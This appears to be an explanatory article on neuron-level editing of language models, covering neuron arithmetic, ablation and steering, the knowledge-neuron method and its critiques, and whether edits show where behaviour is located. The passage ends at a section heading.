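# Neuron-Level Editing: Do Local Changes Make Language Models More Transparent and Reliable?

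## What is a neuron-level edit, and why might it make a model easier to understand?

A neuron-level edit changes a small, chosen set of individual units, or neurons, in a trained neural network and leaves the rest unchanged. The networks discussed here are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). When a language model gets something wrong, its developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on corrected examples. Fine-tuning shifts most of the numbers inside the model by small amounts. A neuron-level edit instead switches a few units off, turns them up, or overwrites their numbers.

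Neuron-level editing grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Supporters argue that a person can understand, check and undo a change to a few identified parts. Sceptics answer that a part rarely has only one function, and that a model's knowledge of a single fact may be spread across a great many parts. Most of this disagreement is about experiments on trained models, though both sides accept the arithmetic behind the experiments, which is short.

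### The arithmetic of a neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, a long list of numbers, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running sum of what all the components so far have produced. Each layer twice computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. First an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token's vector separately. The MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues,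 2020).

The neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP block. In the plain version of the block, each neuron has a list of input weights, k, and an output vector, v. If x is the residual stream when it reaches the block, the neuron's activation is a single number:

a = f(k · x)

Here k · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The function f is usually a simple one such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes (Feucht and Bau, 2024), gives an example with an input of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, so its activation is about 0.67 and researchers say that it fires. A neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3, which ReLU turns into zero, so it doesn't fire.

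The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Leaving out some constants, the block's whole output is the sum of these contributions:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A neuron's activation differs from input to input, while its output vector stays fixed once training ends. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that it pushes in one fixed direction with a strength that depends on the context.

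After its last layer, the model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that word's vector, e, with the final residual stream. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by raising the constant 2.718… to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Since the residual stream is a sum, each word's score is also a sum, to which one neuron directly contributes a × (e · v). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) rank the whole vocabulary by e · v to see which words a neuron promotes. They can do this without giving the model any text, because e · v depends only on stored weights. For one neuron in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the top-ranked words include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

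Most newer models use a gated neuron, which has two lists of input weights where the plain one has a single list:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

(In this formula e is the constant 2.718….) SiLU is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large, so the weights g act as a gate and the weights u set the size and sign of what passes through. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design, SwiGLU, among several others and found that it predicted missing text better than the plain version with the same number of weights. He offered no explanation and attributed the result to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among those that adopted it. Anyone editing such a model has to check the sign of u · x, which can be negative while the gate is open.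 The neuron then subtracts its output vector and lowers the scores of the words that the vector appears to favour.

Neurons are natural units to edit because the function f acts on each one separately. A vector can be split along any set of axes, but f gives the hidden layer natural axes that the residual stream lacks. Arora and colleagues tested how much this matters on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by looking for the smallest set of units that would reproduce the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they picked from the hidden neurons than from the coordinates of the block's output.

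### Three places to make the change

An editor can change a neuron's activation, its output vector, or the input weights that make it fire. A toy model with a two-word vocabulary shows how the results differ. The prompt is "The capital of Ireland is", and the model gives London a score of 1.5 and Dublin a score of 0.5 before one plain neuron's contribution is added. The neuron's output vector, written as its effect on the two words, is (0.2, 0.8). Its activation on this prompt is 2, so it adds 0.4 to London and 1.6 to Dublin. This brings London to 1.9 and Dublin to 2.1, and softmax gives Dublin a probability of 55%.

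| Change to the neuron | London's score | Dublin's score | Probability of Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.1 | 55% |
| Activation set to 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Activation set to an average of 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Activation doubled to 4 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 80% |
| Output vector rewritten to (0.8, 0.2) | 3.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

Switching a neuron off is called ablation, and the usual way to do it is to set the neuron's activation to zero. Some researchers instead set it to the neuron's average over a body of text, which can give a different answer, as the table shows for an average of 0.5. Arora and colleagues prefer the average because zero, though simpler, may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Doubling the activation is an example of steering, which means raising or lowering activations while the model runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and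 colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, classes both ablation and steering as reversible because the stored weights don't change and the model returns to normal once the intervention stops.

An editor can also hold an activation at a fixed value whatever the input. Geva and colleagues did this to GPT-2 in 2022. They read lists of the words each neuron makes more likely, picked ten neurons whose lists contained harmless, positive words such as "safe" and "thank", and held those ten activations at 3, a high value for that model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to extremely toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Finding the neurons took under five minutes. When an automatic toxicity grader chose the ten neurons, the share fell only to 52.7%, so much of the reduction depended on a person reading the lists.

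Rewriting the output vector makes a lasting change to the weights, which affects every input that makes the neuron fire. Suppose the same neuron also fires, with an activation of 1, on "The Abbey Theatre is in", where the rest of the model scores both cities at 1.0. The edit lowers Dublin's probability from 65% to 35%, even though it was not intended to change this answer. The edit has no effect on prompts where the neuron's activation is zero, because the model multiplies the output vector by the activation.

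Editing a neuron's activation can have the same effect as editing its weights. Doubling the activation on every input gives the same result as doubling the neuron's output vector once, and zeroing the activation on every input is the same as setting that vector to zero. But an editor can apply activation edits selectively, on some prompts or for some users, and then stop.

Changing the input weights alters when the neuron fires but not what it adds. In the toy model, k · x is 2 when x is x₀, the residual stream on the Ireland prompt. Subtracting 3x₀/|x₀|² from the input weights, where |x₀| is the length of x₀, lowers this result to −1. ReLU turns it into zero, and Dublin's probability falls to 27%, as it does under ablation. For any other prompt, with residual stream x, the result drops by 3(x₀ · x)/|x₀|². The drop is zero if x is orthogonal to x₀, and 1.5 if x₀ · x is half of |x₀|². How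 narrow the edit is therefore depends on how the model represents other prompts, which the editor does not control. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and the effect of changing either set is multiplied by the result from the other.

In real models, the effect of an edit is harder to calculate for two reasons. First, every layer above the edited neuron takes the altered residual stream as its input, so the edit changes what later neurons and attention blocks add, as well as the neuron's direct contribution to the word scores. Second, many other neurons are active at the same time. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that scored highest in a block's combined output was not the highest-scoring word for any single neuron in that block.

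### How an edit differs from fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues give a formula that covers lasting edits of all sizes. If θ stands for all the weights of the model, the edited weights are

θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where Δθ is the proposed change to each weight and M is a mask that lets the change through in some places and blocks it in others. The editor looks for the Δθ that makes L_target + λ L_preserve as small as possible. The first term measures how far the model still is from the wanted behaviour, the second measures how far it has drifted on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them.

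Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. For each weight, the training procedure calculates which direction would reduce the error and moves the weight slightly that way. A neuron-level edit changes only a few vectors of weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, and the output vector of one of its neurons has 4,096 numbers, so rewriting that vector replaces roughly one weight in two million.

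Some lighter forms of fine-tuning also restrict the mask, so the difference is one of degree. Fine-tuned models can also be studied. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original versions to find which were responsible for the newly trained behaviour. But they had to search for those neurons after training, whereas someone who edits neurons by hand knows from the start which ones are being changed.

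### Early studies of single units

The idea that one unit might have a recognizable function is older than the transformer and comes mostly from work on images. Feucht and Bau trace it to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 searched for the image that would make a given unit respond most strongly. In a network that classified handwritten digits, units in the early layers responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular positions, and units in the late layers to whole digits.

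Later work moved from looking at units to interfering with them. Bau and his co-authors matched units in a scene classifier to objects such as aeroplanes, heads and fur, and then switched some off. Removing one unit that responded to snow lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generated pictures of churches, zeroing twenty units took out more than half of the pixels that showed trees. They could also add things. Turning up the units for doors made the network draw extra doors, though only where a door made sense: in the sky, nothing happened. That last result is an early warning for editors, since it means that the rest of the network has a say in what an edit does. (A unit in these image networks was a filter that produces a whole map of values across the picture, so the match with a language model's neuron is loose.)

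The best-known early case in text dates from 2017. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found one unit, since known as the sentiment neuron, whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. When they held that value fixed while the network wrote, it produced positive or negative reviews, depending on the value they chose.

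Researchers then turned elsewhere, largely because many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping the concepts' representations. Cammarata reopened the argument in autumn 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence and that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks.

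### The argument and its premises

The case for editing neurons as a way to make models easier to understand rests on four premises, each open to test:

1. The neuron has a role that a person can describe.
2. Changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour in the way that the description would lead one to expect.
3. Little else changes.
4. The editor can list the change in full and undo it.

If all four hold for an edit, a person with the list knows what differs between the old model and the new one, and roughly what effect to expect. If any of the first three fails, the list is still accurate but much less useful.

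A description of a neuron's role has to cover both what makes it fire and what it adds when it does. In 2020, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 snippets of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. People can therefore describe what makes these neurons fire, but a typical neuron responds to several patterns, and editing its output vector changes what it adds for all of them. The students also saw only the text that activated each neuron most strongly, which may not resemble the text that activates it weakly.

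Knowing what activates a neuron is not enough to predict what it adds. In the same study, the word that a neuron's output vector most favoured matched the word that came next in its strongest trigger in at most 3.5% of cases, even in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but too low for reliable prediction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about who wrote one of the Gospels and a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it works by subtracting its output vector.

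Recent descriptions are much better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and describe each neuron's role in plain language. A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description reversed 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. By these measures, a good description captures most of what a strongly firing neuron does but misses an appreciable part.

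An experiment by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, supports the second premise, that behaviour changes as expected. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that matter on the same prompts. One group consisted of six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Setting the six neurons to zero changed the first choice to "crucial", with a probability of 0.33. The new word fits the meaning but not the article, as one would expect from the group's description. Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the probability of the model's original first choice changed by 0.42 on average, from a starting level of 0.57, while removing six random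 neurons made almost no difference to most predictions. The model still completed some stock phrases correctly after the edit, such as "to give you an example".

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues describe the neurons' contributions as redundant, so an editor has to silence several to change the outcome. The toy model excluded this possibility because it held the rest of the network fixed and gave one neuron enough weight to decide the outcome. In a real model, an editor may describe a neuron accurately, switch it off, and see no effect.

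Larger models also seem to use more neurons for each prediction. Tigges and colleagues could zero the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6 while raising prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models and found that the share of neurons a model must keep falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed for each token still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Six neurons may be enough to determine a point of grammar, but for most predictions in a large model, any short list of neurons will include only a small part of those involved.

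It is harder to show that an edit changes little else, because that claim covers every other input the model might receive. When Geva and colleagues held ten activations at 3 to make GPT-2 less toxic, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. They considered this increase relatively small, but it is about 17% from changing only ten neurons, and a single average cannot show which kinds of text the model predicts less well. The six neurons in the "an" group seem to have a narrower effect. Of the 20,339 prompts on which they were both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of their layers, 99.7% ended in the article "an". This is good evidence about where the group acts as a unit, but it does not show what each neuron may add on other prompts in combination with other neurons.

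The fourth premise is nearly true by construction, since an editor who keeps a copy of the old output vector can put it back, and an editor of activations need only stop. But this alone gives neuron-level edits little advantage over fine-tuning. Anyone with the earlier version of a fine-tuned model can also restore it, or subtract one set of weights from the other and list every weight that changed. That list would have billions of entries, too many for anyone to read. A neuron-level edit has the advantage of a list short enough to read, but this is useful only if the entries have describable roles. Restoring the old vector also won't restore the old model if developers have trained the model further since the edit, because other weights will have adapted to the edited neuron.

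Much of the confusion about whether such edits are transparent comes from conflating what changed in the weights with what the change does. An editor knows exactly what changed in the weights, such as (0.2, 0.8) becoming (0.8, 0.2) in the toy model. But the effect of the change depends on every input that makes the neuron fire, how strongly it fires there, and how the later layers respond. Learning the effect takes experiments, and Shilov and colleagues needed ten million prompts to find their groups of neurons and ten million more to test them.

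### How researchers score an edit

Experiments often test an edit for efficacy, generalization, and specificity. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the intended prompt. Generalization is whether it also works on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is whether the model's answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Researchers usually write a set of prompts for each test and count how often the model gives the desired answer, which for specificity is the answer it gave before the edit.

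The formula for lasting edits only partly covers these scores. Its target term rewards efficacy and its preservation term rewards specificity, but nothing in it rewards generalization unless the editor includes rewordings among the training examples. An edit can therefore satisfy the formula and still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

Suppose an editor wanted the toy model to name London as the capital of Ireland. Researchers often use deliberate falsehoods like this because the model could not have learned them in training. Rewriting the neuron's output vector cuts the probability of "Dublin" to 10% on the original prompt, so efficacy is high. If the neuron does not fire on "Ireland's seat of government is in", the edit has no effect there, and generalization fails. Specificity also fails, because the edited model now places the Abbey Theatre in London. Both failures occur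 because training determined which inputs the neuron fires on, and those are not exactly the inputs that involve the fact the editor wanted to change.

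## Can a fact be changed by editing a handful of neurons?

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a fact depends on a few neurons and that editing those neurons can change the fact. They identified about four "knowledge neurons" for each fact, and rewriting them made the model give a chosen new answer about a third of the time. Later researchers have disputed how much these neurons influence the answer and whether they hold "knowledge".

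The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. The version in this study has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all.

### How to find a knowledge neuron

Dai and colleagues represented a fact as two entities joined by a relation, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They turned each fact into a prompt with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and counted the model as knowing the fact if it filled the blank with "Dublin". They took their facts from ParaRel, a collection with several expert-written wordings for each relation. After dropping relations with fewer than four wordings, they had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, about nine per fact.

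The next step is to score every neuron for its contribution to the right answer. One possible score is the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation rises. But an important neuron can have a tiny gradient. In the toy model from the first section, one neuron with an activation of 2 raises Dublin's probability to 55%. At an activation of 10, the probability would be 99.3%, and small changes in activation would barely affect it. Multiplying the gradient at that point by the activation gives a score of only 0.04, although switching the neuron off would lower Dublin's probability by 72 percentage points.

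Integrated gradients, a technique that Mukund Sundararajan and two co-authors published in 2017, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path. Dai and colleagues raise the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, a, and compute

Attr = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P(z) is the probability of the right answer with the neuron's activation fixed at z, P′ is the gradient of that probability, and α runs from 0 to 1. In practice they replace the integral with a sum of 20 evenly spaced steps:

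Attr ≈ (a / 20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

For the toy neuron, the sum is 0.282. The exact integral is 0.281, because integrating a gradient gives the total change, P(a) − P(0) = 0.550 − 0.269. A neuron's score is therefore how much the right answer's probability would fall if someone switched off that neuron alone. A high score shows that the neuron influences the answer on that prompt, but not why. A neuron could get the same score by storing the fact, passing it on, or suppressing a rival answer.

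For each prompt, Dai and colleagues select the neurons that score more than a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these may help with grammar or word choice, so they filter the selection by comparing prompts that word the same fact differently. They assume that neurons responsible for the fact will be selected however the prompt is worded, and that the others won't be if the wordings are varied enough. At first, they keep neurons selected for more than 70% of a fact's prompts. Then, for each relation, they raise or lower that cutoff in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

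The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact. The authors tuned the cutoff to produce a number in that range, so the average isn't evidence that BERT stores each fact in about four neurons.

The overlap between facts is better evidence, because nobody tuned it. Pairs of facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, and pairs with the same relation shared 1.23. Ranking neurons by activation alone and applying the same filter gave overlaps of 1.92 and 2.85, out of about four neurons per fact. Attribution therefore finds neurons that are much more specific to a fact, though a fair share of them seem to be tied to the relation.

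### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Suppressing the neurons with the highest activations instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them made the right answer slightly less likely. The knowledge neurons have a large effect for a handful of neurons out of 36,864. But zeroing them still leaves the right answer with about 71% of its former probability, so most of the support for the answer either comes from elsewhere in the network or can still reach the output through other neurons.

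Dai and colleagues also checked whether the neurons respond to the fact in text not used to find them. They collected sentences from the Bing search engine and blanked out a word in each. The neurons' average activation was 0.49 on sentences that contained both entities of a fact, with the second one blanked out. It was close to zero on sentences chosen only for containing the first entity and on random sentences.

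In the Irish example, two neurons had an average activation of 5.77 on the sentence "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". The authors take this as a sign that the neurons respond to the relation and not just to the two names. But the two sentences that activated the neurons most both contain "capital and largest city of Ireland", and the two that activated them least lack the word "capital". Neurons that respond to a common phrase would have produced the same result.

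### Rewriting and erasing

To change an answer, Dai and colleagues edit the neuron's output vector, v. If t is the vector for the old answer in the model's vocabulary and t′ is the vector for the new one, the edited output vector is

v′ = v − t + 8t′

A neuron with activation a now adds an extra a × (8t′ − t) to the residual stream. Ignoring the effect of later layers, this changes the new answer's score by a × (8 t′·t′ − t·t′). A word's vector usually has a much larger dot product with itself than with another word's vector, so the new answer's score usually rises. The rule doesn't refer to Ireland, so the edit is specific to one fact only if the neuron already was. For this reason, the method first discards any neuron shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation.

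The experiment covered ten facts from each relation. Each new answer was chosen at random from entities of the same type, so one city would replace another. The model's prediction changed to the intended answer in 34.4% of cases and to some other word in 14.1%, for a total of 48.5%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed the prediction in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended answer.

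The comparison shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it is a lenient test because many random neurons will barely be active on a given prompt and rewriting them changes little. Using neurons picked for high activation as the control would have made a harder test.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to remove whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They used perplexity to measure the result.

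| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity on that relation | Rise on other relations | That relation, before → after | Other relations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 106.6% | 1.1% | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 141.2% | 10.1% | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

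The edits mostly damage the relations they target, but "erasing" overstates the effect. Perplexity on a one-word blank is one divided by the typical probability of the right word. For citizenship, that probability fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%, so most of it remained. For birthplaces, it was below 0.1% before the edit, so there was little to erase. The side effects also vary considerably. Removing work locations by changing 20 of the model's 36,864 neurons made it about 10% worse on other relations.

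### Grammar by the same method

If attribution picks out stored facts, it should behave differently on something that isn't a fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on grammar. The study used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a grammatical sentence is matched with an ungrammatical one that differs in a single feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The researchers used the same attribution formula and filter to look for neurons behind the choice of the right form in BERT, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

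In BERT, one neuron passed the filter for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A second neuron passed it for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. When Niu and colleagues zeroed the plural neuron, "these" and "those" became less likely, and so did "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. By the standards of the original study, this is a clear success, because the method found a neuron for plural agreement whose effect carried over to new words.

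Niu and colleagues compared how sharply grammar and facts localize. Among other measures, they used the similarity of attribution patterns across prompts, which is 0 if the patterns have nothing in common and 1 if they all point the same way. In BERT, eight types of noun-determiner agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for factual relations. The neurons for both grammar and facts were mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may handle both.

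The finding that grammar localizes about as well as facts is solid for BERT but doubtful for GPT-2. In their own GPT-2 figures, the four agreement patterns they could test scored between 0.15 and 0.24, while no factual relation scored below 0.26. In Llama 2, the two ranges overlap again (0.24 to 0.48 for grammar, 0.16 to 0.80 for facts).

Editing the neurons that Niu and colleagues found gave them little control over the model's choices. After they edited the agreement neurons in BERT, the model still ranked the correct form higher in nearly every sentence. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. In Llama 2, suppressing agreement neurons had a weaker effect even on the probabilities, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron contributing less in a larger model. For facts, they cite 2023 tests by Yunzhi Yao and co-authors, in which the knowledge-neuron edit produced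 the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

These results are compatible with the 29% drop that Dai and colleagues measured. If an answer starts with a probability of 90% and loses 29% of it, it still has 64%. It remains the model's top answer, so a person who sees only that answer would notice no change.

### Do these neurons store knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words appear together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

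One problem is that the edits are too weak. They argue that if the change in probability measures how much of the fact a neuron stores, then these neurons store too little of it to determine the model's answer. This is evidence against the claim that four neurons store the whole fact. It is also what we would expect if the fact were stored in many places and the method had found only a few of them.

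The method also works on grammar. We therefore can't infer that a neuron stores a fact just because attribution found it, since attribution evidently finds whatever helps with the prediction. This leaves open what the neurons for Dublin do. Someone could also reply that grammatical agreement is part of a language model's knowledge.

The evidence about word frequency is harder to answer. Zeroing the plural neuron in BERT also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word with no grammatical number. English allows "scattered rioting", but people use the word more often with plural nouns. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, since zeroing a neuron that represented the grammatical rule would not have affected "scattered". The same explanation would cover the Dublin neurons' association with the phrase "capital and largest city".

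This stems from a disagreement about what "knowledge" requires. For Dai and colleagues, a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. Niu and colleagues also expect the model to get equivalent statements right. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and a model that knows that dentists treat toothache should say the same of tooth pain. Niu and colleagues ran these two tests on ROME, a related method that treats a layer's activations together as one key. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative of one key per neuron. ROME's edits often failed to carry over to the equivalent statements.

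The stricter definition is closer to what people usually mean by knowing a fact. Someone who could answer "What is the capital of Canada?" but not "Which country is Ottawa the capital of?" would seem to have memorized a phrase. But the definition applies to a whole model, and no single part has to meet it. An edit may fail to carry over to the reversed question because the model stores the two directions separately and the editor changed only one. In that case, the neurons would still store something, though less than the fact as a person understands it.

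A defender of knowledge neurons can therefore make a narrower claim than that four neurons contain a fact. In BERT, a few neurons have an unusually large effect on a particular answer across several wordings, they affect unrelated facts much less, and changing them moves the answer's probability in the expected direction. Dai and colleagues often use this narrower sense when they write that neurons "express" a fact, although they also hypothesize that the MLP blocks store it. The narrower claim is enough for someone who wants to make an answer less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will change or that the model will use the new one consistently.

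### Tests on later models

Researchers still use the attribution method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons that respond to knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to try to make a model less biased. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) used a different method to look for knowledge neurons in a model that describes images. Neither study re-tests the original findings, but several others have re-tested parts of them on open models with up to about nine billion weights.

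One test has supported the suppression result and another has gone against it. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) zeroed knowledge neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models, which they found with a later variant of the method. This cut the probability of the right answer by roughly 45%, a larger drop than in BERT, though a fact in these models could involve 20 or more neurons. They were mainly interested in sparse autoencoder features, which are units learned by a second model, and zeroing the best of those had nearly twice the effect.

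In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) got the opposite result in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. On 20 factual prompts, he zeroed the 20 neurons with the highest attribution. The right answer became more likely on 17 of the prompts, and its probability rose by 8 percentage points on average. This is surprising because zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score should, by definition, lower the answer's probability. Either the neurons act differently as a group, or the ranking included neurons that push strongly against the right answer.

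Balogh suggests that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that removing them lets the factual answer through from the attention blocks. He compares them to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destination. Mostly the same neurons appeared regardless of the fact, and eight of them were in the top 20 on at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Before rewriting a fact, Dai and colleagues dropped neurons common to many facts, which would probably remove neurons like these. Filtering by wording would not, since they appear under every wording. Balogh's result is a good reason to distrust raw attribution scores, but it covers one layer of a small model from 2019, and he leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

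The assumption behind the filter, that different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons, has held up poorly. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested it by running the attribution method on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, they took the neurons found for any wording and calculated the share found for at least two. That share fell below their cutoff for 44% of facts in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 and 84% in Llama 3, and it averaged 3 or 4% among those facts. Even among the Llama 3 facts above the cutoff, it averaged 16%. Two other attribution methods gave similar figures, so the low overlap is unlikely to come from one method's formula. In these models, most of the neurons that the method finds seem to be specific to one wording, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact has a few neurons of its own.

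Chen and colleagues also retested the update rule. In Llama 3, it succeeded on the edited prompt about 30% of the time, close to the 34% in BERT. For the 84% of facts with little overlap between wordings, it succeeded on rewordings 8% of the time.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports neurons shared by facts with the same relation. Switching off more of these neurons degrades more facts, and some of them serve two relations that have little connection. Shilov and colleagues used a different method to find six "an" neurons, which supports the finding that a grammatical pattern can depend on a few neurons. In that case, the edit often did change the model's first choice.

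The original edit uses a crude rule for rewriting neurons, so its poor success rate doesn't show that a handful of neurons is too few. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the original edit on GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model from 2021. The edited model gave the intended answer in 18.1% of cases, compared with 21.5% for the unedited model. Their own editor also changes only the output vectors of selected neurons, but it selects neurons by their direct contribution to the answer's score and uses optimization to find what to add to each vector. It succeeded in 99.8% of cases on the same test.

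## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

An edit as reliable as the one by Pan and colleagues may seem to show that the rewritten neurons had held the old answer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes this kind of reasoning in four steps. A researcher picks a likely place in the model, records the activity there on some inputs, changes that activity, and takes the expected change in behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cites more than a dozen studies that check their findings this way, including the one by Dai and colleagues.

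The inference fails if an edit somewhere else would have worked just as well. In several of the experiments below, it did.

### Three meanings of "located"

A behaviour can be located in a part of a model in three senses: someone can read the relevant information from that part, disrupt the behaviour by interfering with the part, or change the behaviour by editing the part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that separates these senses. Given a number x, the network sets three hidden units to x, 0 and x. Its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. Suppose the input is 5 and an editor wants the output to be 1.

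| Unit | Value | Can someone read the input from it? | Output after zeroing it | Can editing it make the output 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Yes | 5 | No |
| Second | 0 | No | 5 | Yes, by setting it to −2 |
| Third | 5 | Yes | 0 | Yes, by setting it to 1 |

The first unit holds a perfect copy of the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second holds no information, and switching it off changes nothing, yet an editor can use it to produce any output. Only the third unit holds the information, changes the output when switched off, and lets an editor control the output. An editor who tried only the second unit would succeed every time and still be wrong about which unit carries the number.

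### Tracing a fact and then editing it

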